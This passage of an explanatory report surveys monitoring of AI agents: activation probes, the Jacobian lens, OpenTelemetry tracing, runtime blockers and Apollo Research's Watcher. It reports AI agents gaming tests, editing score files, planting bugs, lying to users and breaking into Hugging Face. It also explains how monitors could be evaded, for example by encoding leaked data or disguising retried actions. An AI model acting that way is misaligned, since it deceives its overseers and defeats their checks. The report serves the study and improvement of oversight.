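so that scores come out near 1 for deceptive transcripts and near 0 for honest ones. The model itself doesn't change. In use, the formula gives every new token a score between 0 and 1, and the developer averages these over a response, or takes the highest, and compares the result with a threshold. The probe gives no reasons, so an alert has to go to a person or a language model that can read the transcript.

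Probes take very little extra computation because the agent has already computed the activations. This one needs 8,192 multiplications per token, whereas a language-model reader with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 70 billion, over eight million times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar saving of six orders of magnitude. Its probes flagged conversations that might lead to significant harm about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text.

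Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested probes for deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained the probes on simple examples, such as a model following instructions to be honest or deceptive, and tested them on more realistic ones in which Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this too weak for a robust defence, and at that threshold a company with millions of ordinary conversations would get tens of thousands of false alarms.

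Probes often fail on data unlike their training examples. Fitting a probe uses any difference between the two groups of examples, so if the deceptive ones are all role-play, the probe may learn to detect fiction rather than deception. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that existing probe designs performed poorly when inputs went from short to long, which is a problem for monitoring agents that work for hours.

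Longer runs give a probe more chances to raise a false alarm. If a probe wrongly gives a high score to one token in 100,000, independently of the others, and a single high score triggers an alert, a harmless run of 200,000 tokens has an 86% chance of causing one. Averaging the scores avoids this but can hide a short offence in a long run. The DeepMind researchers designed probes that handled length better, but found that the probes also needed varied training data to be broadly reliable.

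They got the best accuracy for the computing used by pairing probes with a language model that reads the text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also combines scores from probes and text classifiers, in a system that works in stages. The system used one-fortieth as much computing as Anthropic's baseline classifier and refused 0.05% of real traffic. Both companies were trying to stop misuse by users, so these results are only indirect evidence about an agent that misbehaves on its own.

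### Reading words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), point out two further limits of probes. A probe measures a single concept that a researcher chose in advance, and it may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no labelled examples.

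For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect what the model goes on to say. It uses a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that records how the final layer's activations respond to small changes at that layer. Averaging these matrices over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix, *J*, and separates a general disposition to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. The lens multiplies a new activation *h* by *J*, then applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The scores rank the words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later.

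The lists can reveal things that the text doesn't. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score. The lens listed "realistic" around the point where the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. In another run, the model failed to find a software bug and decided to plant one. "Fake" topped the list before the model wrote any word related to deception. If the shop's agent had changed the test without writing step 4, lists like these might have provided the missing evidence.

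The paper also tested models that researchers had deliberately trained to have faults. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens ranked words such as "secretly" and "fraud" highly at the start of this model's responses, while those words were almost absent for a normal model. The lens showed no difference on other subjects, which is consistent with the model's bad behaviour being confined to code.

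The lens also lets researchers change the model's internal activity, which they cannot do by reading logs. In a staged scenario that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" as the model processed the prompt. When the researchers removed the internal patterns for such words, the share of runs in which the model described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model had therefore behaved well partly because it represented the scenario as fake.

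The lens's output is seriously ambiguous when used for monitoring. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.6 was planting a bug, when Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test, and when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognised planted search results. An alarm triggered by that word would flag a model that spotted an attack as readily as one that committed fraud. The lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, so a person or another model would still have to read the transcript to find out what was fake and who had faked it.

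It also handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. Forty prompts are far too few to show whether it would raise false alarms on one run in 100, let alone one in 10,000. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, has replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. This is reassuring about the method but doesn't establish its false alarm rate.

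The lens may miss practised behaviour entirely. When researchers swapped the internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as Claude read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Well-rehearsed skills evidently don't depend on the patterns the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that sufficiently practised misconduct might not depend on them either.

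### Internal-state monitoring as a successor

The case for monitoring a model's internal states is that they may reveal misconduct that text monitors now miss. Models increasingly carry out short, simple misconduct without writing about it, but they still need internal computation to do it. Pachocki says that OpenAI can rely less and less on the chain of thought, partly because agents now mix reasoning with messages to people and other agents, and developers have to supervise those messages. He sees great value in monitors that combine the text with direct access to the network's internals. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to relying on visible reasoning alone.

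There is some evidence that models have less control over their internal patterns than over their text. Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model to copy out a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It copied the sentence perfectly, but the forbidden concept still ranked among the top five words in the lens in nearly every trial. In OpenAI's test, Astra followed most instructions about its written reasoning. The comparison is loose, because the tasks differ and being told not to think of something brings it to mind. A model trying to hide its own plan might be better at suppressing the internal pattern.

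Training is a bigger threat than deliberate suppression. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when penalizing detected cheating leads a system to hide it. A system gains by hiding its cheating if it loses fewer points by hiding than it would from the penalty, and if hidden cheating scores higher than honest work. For example, if a monitor catches 90% of open cheating and the penalty is 10 points, open cheating loses 9 points on average, so it is worth giving up 2 points to hide it. Honest work earns nothing on a task the system can't solve, and if cheating and hiding both lose few points, only near-certain detection will deter concealment.

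This reasoning applies equally to probes and to monitors that read text. Hochberg also analysed 266 published training runs and found that a trained model could score low on a probe and still have problems. Scoring the same outputs with representations that training had not altered revealed some of these problems, but others appeared only in checks of behaviour. He proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one. If only the training monitor shows improvement, the system has probably learned to satisfy that monitor.

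A experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows how readily training can change a model's internal patterns. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then became more prominent in the lens during uninterrupted tasks, and the model's average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the new patterns, the score rose to 0.22, so the patterns accounted for most of the drop. But a developer who rewarded a model for showing reassuring words in the lens would have less reason to trust those words.

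Internal monitoring has practical drawbacks too. A probe is trained on one model's activations and must be retrained for the next model, whereas a text monitor can at least attempt to read any model that writes English. Developers have plenty of staged deception to train probes on, but very few confirmed cases of an agent deceiving them for its own ends, which is what they most want to detect. Most customers and outside reviewers also never receive activations, so if a provider replaced readable reasoning with an internal score, they would have to take the score on trust.

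For now, the stronger argument is for using internal signals alongside text. If a text monitor misses 20% of bad runs and a probe misses 30%, and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 6%. Training both on the same staged examples would make their misses overlap, and flagging a run when either one alerts produces more false alarms than using one alone. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking whether methods that read the model's internals also identify the passages that a text monitor marks as important. The most informative runs may be those where the two give different results, such as when the transcript contains an innocent explanation but the probe score is high.

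## What commercial agent monitoring products do

Commercial monitoring products have no access to the model's activations and often lack its full reasoning, so they work mainly with data that passes through the customer's own software, such as requests to the model, its replies, tool calls and tool results. The table groups these products by function, although many combine two or more.

| Type of product | What it collects | What it scores | Who receives the result | What the customer buys |
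|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing and debugging | Timings, token counts, errors and, optionally, the text of each step | Nothing, unless the customer sets a rule | Engineers who build the agent | A searchable record of runs |
| Quality scoring of live traffic | The same record, with the text | Whether answers are relevant, correct or helpful | Engineers and product managers | Scores and trends |
| Runtime security | Requests and tool calls before they take effect | Breaches of policy, such as sending out private data | The software that enforces the policy, and a security team | The power to stop an action |
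| Monitors for coding agents | Commands, file edits and the session around them | The risk of each action, and sometimes of the whole session | The developer, the agent and sometimes a security team | Fewer approval requests and fewer costly accidents |

LangSmith, Langfuse, Arize Phoenix and Datadog all offer tracing. LangSmith is made by LangChain, which also makes a popular framework for building agents. The code for Langfuse and Phoenix is public, so customers can run them on their own servers. Datadog adds agent tracing to a product that many companies already use to monitor their servers and databases. Honeycomb's *Instrumenting AI Agents* describes a similar product, which tracks prompts, responses, token usage, tool calls and calls to other agents, and shows them on a timeline.

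Tracing is most useful to an engineer who already has a question. If the online shop's agent becomes slow, for example, a trace might show that one tool takes 40 seconds to reply. The engineer could also set an alert that triggers when more than 2% of tool calls fail. But that alert would miss the agent's edit to the test, because the edit was a successful tool call.

### Traces, spans and attributes

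Many of these products can exchange data through OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for logs, metrics and traces. Its conventions for generative AI give each operation and piece of data an agreed name. OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* explains that agents needed their own conventions because some agent frameworks recorded their own activity while others relied on outside tools.

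A trace records one run as a set of spans, one for each timed operation, and a span can contain other spans. Attributes are named values attached to a span, such as `gen_ai.request.model` for the requested model.

Suppose the shop's agent makes one model call, which returns a tool call to change the expected value in the failing test. The agent's software then makes the edit. The trace has one span for the whole run, and inside it one span for the model call and another for the tool call. The table uses invented values to show the main fields defined in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

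| Span | Default fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent tax-helper` (the whole run) | Provider, model, agent name and version, conversation ID, token counts | Standing instructions, messages, list of available tools |
| `chat` (the model call) | Provider, model requested, model that replied, 2,140 input tokens, 310 output tokens, reason the output ended | Standing instructions, messages sent and received, list of available tools |
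| `execute_tool edit_file` (the tool call) | Tool name, type and description, call ID | Arguments (the file's name, and 2.67 in place of 2.68) and the tool's result |

Each span also has start and end times, an operation name and, if the operation failed, an error type. The default column includes both the fields the conventions require and those they recommend, so a real trace may lack some of them.

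With the default fields alone, an engineer can tell that the agent called a model and then ran an editing tool without an error. The trace doesn't show which file the agent changed or what it wrote. A monitor that received only this trace couldn't tell the bad edit from a proper repair. If the shop turned on tool arguments, the trace would show the new value. If it also turned on messages, a reviewer could compare the edit with the agent's final report.

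OpenTelemetry asks the makers of recording software to leave this content out by default because it is often large and sensitive. A company can instead record it on the spans, which suits testing, or keep it in a separate store and put only a reference on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems with a lot of traffic or sensitive data, since the company can then let engineers see the timings without showing them customers' messages.

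A busy company may also keep only a sample of its traces, which will probably leave out any single bad run. The conventions allow for software that uploads the content of every model call to a separate store, whether or not the trace is in the sample. A company probably needs something like this to monitor individual runs, though it doesn't need it to measure average response time.

Reasoning is harder to record because the model provider may not send it, and turning on optional text recording can't recover what was never sent. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of the available fields, includes one for the number of tokens the model used for reasoning. A developer might be able to tell from that number that an agent had stopped writing much reasoning, but not what it wrote.

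### A standard still in development

The conventions are useful but unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the software company TrueFoundry, explains that OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could change independently of the rest of the project. Their status there was "Development", and as of 21 August the repository had no official release. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* mentions no stable release in its summaries for the months up to October.

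This status means that details can change between releases. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry says that software that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep sending the old names unless the customer switches. Two services at the same company could therefore use different names for the same field, and a monitoring rule that looks only for the new name would miss the older service without reporting an error.

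Support for the conventions also varies. A product may use the right field names but the wrong data types, or convert the data to its own format before storing it. An engineer can check this more reliably by inspecting a few raw spans than by trusting a claim of compatibility.

A trace contains only what someone has written code to record. A November 2026 post on OpenTelemetry's *Blog* describes the work this takes for each new agent framework: finding places to attach the recording code, matching the framework's operations to the conventions, testing the result, and maintaining it as the framework changes. Another post that month notes that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

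The conventions can help capture what happens after an agent sends a request to a remote tool, which is otherwise missing from the record. Wang describes separate conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. They let the agent's software pass an identifier to the remote server so the server's spans can join the same trace. This works only if the server's operator has also set up recording, and many outside suppliers may have no reason to share their traces.

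### Quality scores for live traffic

LangSmith and Langfuse offer online evaluation, in which the grader can be a fixed rule or a language model with instructions such as "judge whether this reply resolves the customer's request". Users of these products usually want to know whether quality is rising or falling, and which kinds of request the agent handles badly.

OpenTelemetry's conventions have fields for the name of the measure, the score, a label such as "pass" or "relevant", and an explanation. The label matters because products use different scales, so a score of 1 might mean "relevant" in one product and "not relevant" in another. Combining scores without their labels could give meaningless results. OpenTelemetry defines only how to record a score, and a separate grader has to produce it.

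A run can get a high quality score even when a safety monitor should flag it. A grader given only the developer's request and the agent's final answer would probably give the shop's agent a high score. A grader also given the tool arguments could catch the trick, but only if its instructions included checking the agent's report against its actions.

Scoring only a small sample of traffic saves money and is sensible for a customer who wants to improve replies. Preventing a single disastrous action requires a product that checks every risky action before it happens.

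### Blocking actions at runtime

A runtime security product has to intercept an agent's action after the agent chooses it and before it takes effect. The product can run as a gateway, which is a server that the agent's traffic passes through, or as a hook, which is a small piece of code that the agent's software runs before each tool call. It compares the proposed action with the customer's policy and then allows it, refuses it or asks a person to decide. Security teams usually set the policy and receive the alerts.

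A product's position in the agent's system determines what it can check. A gateway between the agent and its model can inspect the model's request for a tool call, but it can't inspect the tool's result until the agent sends it back to the model. A hook can inspect the exact command just before it runs, but neither a hook nor a gateway shows what a script does after it starts.

The customer must also decide whether the agent can keep acting when the monitor is unavailable. If it can, its actions go unchecked during an outage, but blocking it halts everyone's work. A company might reasonably let the agent keep editing draft code but block payments until the monitor is back.

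### Approval monitors inside coding tools

If a coding agent asks the developer to approve every command, the developer may start approving requests without reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode that decides whether to allow or block the agent's next action. Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, has an auto-review mode. Both modes are meant to reduce approval requests without letting dangerous actions through.

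These monitors come with the coding tool, and their results go mainly to the developer and the agent. In *Watcher*, a technical guide to its own monitoring product, Apollo Research calls both modes good products but says they suit one developer with one agent better than a security team that oversees many. It also objects that the monitor comes from the same company as the agent. Apollo says its tests found GPT models too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning. These comparisons come from a competitor, although Apollo says it is working with Anthropic and OpenAI to make the products work together.

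Apollo Research has also tested both modes for their makers. Its *AI Agent Monitoring* lists a pilot with Anthropic, described in July 2026, and one with OpenAI that September. The OpenAI pilot found vulnerabilities in auto-review, which the two organisations were working on in October. The built-in monitors have therefore had some outside testing, but Apollo has a commercial interest in the area, and customers can't tell from a list of vulnerabilities what share of dangerous actions either monitor stops.

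### Watcher

Apollo Research, the safety organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, sells Watcher to companies that use coding agents. In February 2026, Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* announced Watcher and a partnership with Tailscale, a networking company whose gateway collects agents' logs across an organisation. At that point, Watcher analysed past sessions and alerted developers to problems in current ones. It can now block actions, which was only planned at the time.

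Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes how Watcher decides which agent actions to block. Fixed rules first settle about 55% of actions, for example by approving commands that only read files. A fast, cheap language model checks the rest and passes doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model for a final decision. Apollo says that Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000 in everyday use.

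The two models score each action from 1 to 10 for severity, which Apollo defines as the loss of control that the action would cause or reveal. An action can therefore get a high score even if it does no immediate damage. For example, if an agent has just read a planted instruction and then tries to open a file of passwords, Watcher can block it, because the agent would probably leak the passwords next.

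| Severity | Example | When Watcher may block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Running tests; disabling an unreliable test in unsaved local work | Never |
| 4–6 | Opening a credentials file without needing it; bypassing a team's review | Under strict settings |
| 7–8 | Overwriting a shared main branch; starting an unmonitored agent with broad permissions | Under permissive settings too |
| 9–10 | Exposing passwords; sending out a company's private code | Always |

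The default threshold is 6. When an action reaches it, Watcher either refuses the action or asks the developer. If Watcher refuses, it tells the agent why, so the agent can try something safer without waiting for a person. An agent determined to carry out the action could use the same explanation to disguise its next attempt. However, Watcher's final reviewer sees more of the session's history than the first model, which may help it notice repeated attempts.

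Watcher reviews a window of the session in the background to look for problems that develop over many steps, such as an agent drifting off its task or saying it has finished without checking. This review can use a more capable model because nobody is waiting for it. If the scores are high enough, Watcher can add a reminder to the agent's instructions, and Apollo says agents generally follow such reminders. A separate web application lets security teams search past sessions, see which failures are becoming more common and send alerts to Slack.

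The test-editing agent would probably get past the blocking part. Disabling an unreliable test in local work scores 3 on Apollo's scale, and changing one number in a test looks similar. Apollo intends the blocking part to stop harm that is immediate and hard to reverse, and leaves the rest to slower review. The background review would have a better chance of catching the agent, but the default security monitor scores nine kinds of organisational harm, such as leaked credentials and damaged infrastructure. A false progress report is not among them, so the shop would need a monitor with different criteria.

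Apollo Research says that security teams set the firm limits and engineers can adjust other settings within them. Engineers see each blocked action with an explanation. Companies can let Apollo host the system or run it on their own servers. If they run it themselves, the default monitors still send parts of each session to Anthropic and Google, whose models they use. Enterprise customers can avoid this by connecting models they run themselves.

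### How Apollo measured Watcher's performance

Apollo claims that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures, with less than 1% false positives on benign tool calls, and adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent. It has published separate figures for the default version and the cheaper Lite version.

| | Default | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| First model and threshold | GPT-5.6 Luna, 6 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 |
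| Final model and threshold | Claude Opus 4.7, 6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 |
| Share of severity 8–10 actions caught | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| Share of severity 1–3 actions blocked | None | Under 1% |
| Added cost | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Added time | 6–8% | 8–12% |

The detection rates come from 1,965 tool calls in 900 sessions. Apollo took real sessions from its own staff and from the SWE-chat dataset, then used an automated process to insert failures of a chosen kind and severity. Real sessions are messier than invented ones, so this is a better test than one built entirely from artificial tasks. But because Apollo inserted the failures, the results don't show how Watcher would do against an agent that learns from being blocked.

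The labels also depend on language models. A researcher scored more than 100 attack steps by hand, and Apollo used those scores to check a larger labelling process based on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Watcher uses Claude Opus 4.7 for its final decision. If the Claude models tend to miss the same dangers, the labeller and the monitor could both rate a dangerous action as harmless, and Watcher's mistake would be counted as a correct decision.

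Apollo chose Watcher's models, thresholds and context to get the best results on its own evaluations. It doesn't mention holding back separate cases for a final test. Watcher may therefore do somewhat worse on new cases, as the trained monitors in earlier studies did on unfamiliar misconduct.

The headline rates also exclude actions with scores in the middle of the scale. Watcher's default threshold is 6, but the detection rate covers only actions that score 8 or above, and the false positive rate covers only those that score 3 or below. Missing an action that scores 7 or blocking one that scores 4 therefore changes neither rate. The monitor is most likely to be wrong about actions in this middle range, and developers are most likely to disagree with it there.

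Within the high range, the default version caught every action that scored 9 or 10, so all its misses were at severity 8. If the three scores were equally common in the test, Watcher caught about 79% of the actions at severity 8. These results are more reassuring about leaked passwords than about an agent that gives itself lasting administrator rights.

Watcher's block rate in everyday use is more informative about false alarms than the advertised limit. If Watcher blocked 1% of benign calls, a session with 300 calls would have about three needless interruptions. In everyday use, it blocks fewer than one in 1,000 actions, or at most about one every three such sessions, including justified blocks. But this figure comes from Apollo's account of day-to-day traffic, and a bank's engineers may trigger more alarms than a research group's do.

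Apollo measured cost and delay on 7,500 tool calls from its own recent coding sessions. At those rates, a company that spends $10,000 a month on coding agents would pay $300 to $500 more, and an hour-long session would take about four minutes longer. Lite costs less but adds more delay than the default. The cost depends on the customer's work, since a team whose agents mostly read files would send fewer actions to the expensive model than a team whose agents often change live servers.

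Apollo found that monitors usually do better when they see more of the session. To save money, it suggests showing them everything except the tools' output, which makes up most of the text, and says this reduces accuracy only slightly. But planted instructions, one of the threats on Watcher's list, often reach an agent through a tool's output, so a monitor without that output would have to infer the attack from the agent's change of behaviour.

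Nobody outside Apollo seems to have published a test of Watcher's figures. Apollo has disclosed more about its method than advertisements normally do, including the models, thresholds and scoring scale. An outside group could use these details to build its own test. Until one does, the 93% is best treated as the company's result on its own cases. A prospective customer could learn more by running Watcher on a few weeks of its own sessions, with some staged failures that Apollo hasn't seen.

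### Prices and ownership

Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* announces a free version that a developer can install in under a minute. It works with Claude Code and Codex, connects to Apollo's servers and keeps a history of sessions. Apollo asks teams that want to host Watcher themselves to contact it. A free product makes sense in a market where Anthropic and OpenAI already include approval monitors in their coding tools. Beyond what those monitors do, Apollo can mainly sell common rules for agents from different companies and a view across all of a customer's developers.

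Larger companies are also buying specialist vendors. In April 2026 Cisco announced that it intended to acquire Galileo, which makes observability software for language models. A new owner can make a monitoring product part of a wider security or infrastructure package, and can also change its price or data storage terms. Customers who record their traces in OpenTelemetry's format can switch products more easily, although Wang warns that they may still have to rewrite searches and custom fields. They would also have to rewrite their alert rules and scoring instructions, and measure the new monitor's errors from scratch.

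## Where commercial monitoring and safety research meet and part

Companies that buy monitoring products mostly want to know whether their agents work, what they cost and whether they might leak something, while safety researchers want to know whether an agent would deceive or sabotage the people who rely on it. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, AI developers use their own agents for safety research and model training, and they too are concerned that a misaligned agent could use this access to sabotage efforts to understand AI risks.

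| | Commercial monitoring | Safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Failures sought | Errors, high costs, leaks, breaches of company policy | Deception, sabotage, attempts to evade oversight |
| Assumed agent | Careless, or tricked by an outsider | Possibly working against the people who oversee it |
| False alarms | Very few, because each one may interrupt a developer | More in the early stages, where another model reviews them |
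| Evidence | Messages, tool calls and perhaps a summary of the reasoning | Often the full reasoning, and sometimes activations |
| Publication | Headline results, mostly on private data | Papers and system cards, with some details withheld |

These tendencies have many exceptions. Security products already plan for an adversary, though usually a person who plants instructions for the agent to follow. A Meetup listing for a talk by Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, goes further and describes coding agents themselves as "untrusted infrastructure actors". Treating the agent as a possible adversary changes what a monitor has to do. A rule that blocks outgoing messages containing a password will stop an agent from leaking it by accident, but an agent trying to leak it can encode it first.

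Access to a model's reasoning and activations depends more on who runs the monitor than on its purpose. Developers have access to everything their models produce, including when they sell approval monitors with their coding tools. Outside safety groups may have no more access than a commercial vendor. METR and UK AISI have each had to run some tests with only summaries of the reasoning.

Both sides vary in how much they publish. Apollo has published the models and thresholds behind Watcher, while AI developers have published detection figures that outsiders can't reproduce. Both have a reason to keep details secret, since anyone who knows a monitor's rules can plan how to evade them.

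### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm costs a company $10 of a developer's time, and a leaked password costs it $50,000. Blocking a suspicious action is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above about 1 in 5,000. So the company should accept thousands of false alarms to prevent one leak, but vendors aim for far fewer.

One reason is that developers can bypass or switch off a monitor that annoys them, and it then catches nothing. Apollo Research cites a 2025 survey by the security company Snyk in which 80% of developers said they bypassed their organisation's security policies for AI code. Both companies sell security software, which is a reason to treat the figure with some caution.

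AI developers accept more false alarms in the early, automated stages of a pipeline than in stages where a person has to respond, which is partly why OpenAI limits paging. So the acceptable number of false alarms depends more on whether a person has to handle them than on whether the monitor is commercial.

The commercial calculation also leaves out harm to others. A buyer counts its own $50,000, but if its agent breaks into another company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, much of the damage falls on people who had no say in the buyer's threshold.

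### Failures that both sides want to catch

Some failures matter to both commercial monitoring and safety research, such as agents that exceed their instructions or claim success they haven't achieved. In February 2026, Apollo Research reported that coding agents in production were strategically lying to their users and taking initiative far beyond their instructions. A customer would complain about either behavior, and both are mild versions of what safety researchers fear.

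The online shop and a safety researcher would still use the shop's trajectory differently. The shop needs to know that the agent changed the test, because the shop has to restore 2.68 and fix the tax function. A researcher would want to rerun the task many times to see how often the agent conceals the shortcut and whether it behaves better when it believes someone is watching. The shop has little reason to pay for those extra runs.

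Tuning a monitor to catch careless agents also does little to prepare it for deceptive ones. Most of what Google DeepMind's prototype flagged was misunderstandings and overeagerness, and a monitor tuned on such cases learns from agents that weren't trying to hide. Yang and colleagues found that even a large training set may not help with a kind of misconduct it doesn't include. A product that reliably catches false progress reports may therefore do badly at catching sabotage.

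### What passes between research and products

Apollo Research does both commercial monitoring and safety research. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It raised money from investors for a separate product team and bought the intellectual property it needed from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. Philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and some of its research.

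Staff move in the same direction, and the product also brings in new people. In *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, the organisation says that it will keep improving monitors and that applicants don't need a formal background in AI safety. This is one organisation's experience, so it doesn't show how common the exchange is.

Methods also pass from research into products. Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) describes how Apollo might usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on making very good monitors for coding agents. In its early results, neither monitors that investigate with tools nor pairs of monitors that debate each other had beaten the simpler method of combining several monitors' scores in an ensemble. Fine-tuning also helped.

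In return, researchers get real trajectories and learn how agents fail in practice. Apollo inserts failures into real coding sessions, drawing on a library of more than 40 descriptions. Some are based on actual incidents and others on theorized failures such as scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals.

Labelling these sessions is hard because Apollo needs a good monitor to produce the labels it would use to train one. Apollo gives the labelling model information that a monitor in use would lack, such as the attack strategy behind the inserted failure, because checking for a known attack is much easier than finding an unknown one. This works only for inserted failures, so it can't reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

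Privacy limits how much real data reaches researchers. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026) invites organisations with a lot of agent logs to have them analysed. But the company's *Introducing Watcher for AI Oversight* promises customers that they can run the monitor themselves so that sensitive logs never leave their control. A customer that does this gives researchers no data unless it separately agrees to share. Banks and hospitals seem especially likely to keep their logs private, which would leave some of the most consequential uses of agents poorly represented in research.

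### Whether customers will pay for safety

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues that some products can be both profitable and useful for preventing extreme risks from AI, and that agent monitoring is the most obvious one. He expects many companies to want it and, as a guide to the possible market, notes that IT security is about 5% to 10% the size of the IT market. He says a well-calibrated monitoring pipeline is easy to adapt to other kinds of failure, so work on detecting leaked data could later help detect scheming. He also expects the most capable future systems to be scaled-up versions of today's. Even if their reasoning becomes unreadable, he thinks their interactions with other software will probably stay in English or code for longer.

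Hobbhahn accepts that the argument depends on whether improving a product for its customers also makes advanced AI safer. In the longer version of *The case for AGI safety products*, he calls such products an actively bad idea if the two goals diverge, and says that his expectations for monitoring have "not yet been verified in practice". The evidence on unfamiliar misconduct also suggests that adapting monitoring products would not be easy. A company may be able to reuse its pipeline for a new kind of failure, but it would still need new examples and tests.

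In *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes favour AI safety startups, though they concede that markets are terrible at pricing safety. Mawby is building one, and Landes works at BlueDot, which runs courses and supports new ventures in the field. They argue that sales show whether anyone wants a product, whereas researchers on grants can spend years on the wrong problem. They also think governments can require safety measures more easily once companies can buy them.

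Sceptics think customers will pay mainly for reliability. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post, who was also considering building safety monitors, worried that in practice they would just make AI dependable enough to sell, when companies might otherwise use it less. Someone involved in Apollo's decision to build monitors agreed that they could make commercial uses of AI more effective, but thought they were unlikely to speed up development of the most advanced models.

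*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant in a US government workshop who said that, without customer support for monitoring, customers had "no incentive" to pay for it as an extra feature.

Apollo's marketing stresses easy installation, few interruptions and low cost, which fits the sceptics' account of what customers want. But customers who buy a product for convenience can still end up safer, because a company that installs a monitor to protect its databases can add a deception detector to it.

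A better test is whether customers keep paying for a detector that never finds anything. Sabotage may be very rare, so a team trying to save money could reasonably question running that check on every session. The Oxford and SaferAI study of AI developers' controls identified the same pressure to remove rules that had never caught anything. The evidence so far suggests that customers want reliable agents with little friction, but there is hardly any evidence on whether they will pay for protection against deliberate misconduct.

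A safety company may also change its aims under commercial pressure. A commenter on Mawby and Landes's essay said that AI safety companies had a very bad record of sticking to their original purpose. Someone defending the essay replied that Anthropic was the strongest example, but that there were too few cases to establish a pattern. Apollo has tried to protect its purpose by reserving one of its three board seats, and later two of six, for independent directors who may put the mission first. These directors have a third of the votes in either case, and Apollo's announcement mentions no veto.

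Companies also have reasons to keep their discoveries secret. Mawby and Landes reply that without these companies, the discoveries might not happen at all. They acknowledge that this assumes companies bring new people and money into the field instead of taking them from non-profits. Apollo raised new investment but also moved an existing organisation into a company, so it only partly fits that assumption.

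### The gaps NIST found

The workshop was one of three that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, held in 2025. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. Rao and colleagues combined the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers in a report, NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026. The report uses "monitoring" for any measurement of an AI system after release, so the term covers some of what evaluators do.

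| Type of monitoring | What it checks | A problem on NIST's list |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Too few reliable examples with known right answers |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent | Logs scattered across many systems |
| Human factors | Whether its output is good and clear to people | Little understanding of what users intend |
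| Security | Whether it resists attack and misuse | Systems that behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | A complex and changing set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it benefits people widely | No agreed measures of benefit |

Commercial products mostly cover the first two rows and parts of the security and compliance rows. Deceptive behaviour, the central concern of much safety research, is the only listed barrier specific to security.

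Many other problems affect every row. Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. Developers and the companies that use their models hold different information and have little reason to share it. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies to monitor their own compliance after so many failures. Limited visibility into model reasoning is another of these problems, so some of the safety researchers' concerns also apply to ordinary users of AI.

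The list is a useful record of what practitioners found difficult, but it doesn't rank the problems by importance or require anyone to fix them. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and participants might give deception more weight today.

### What the EU AI Act will require

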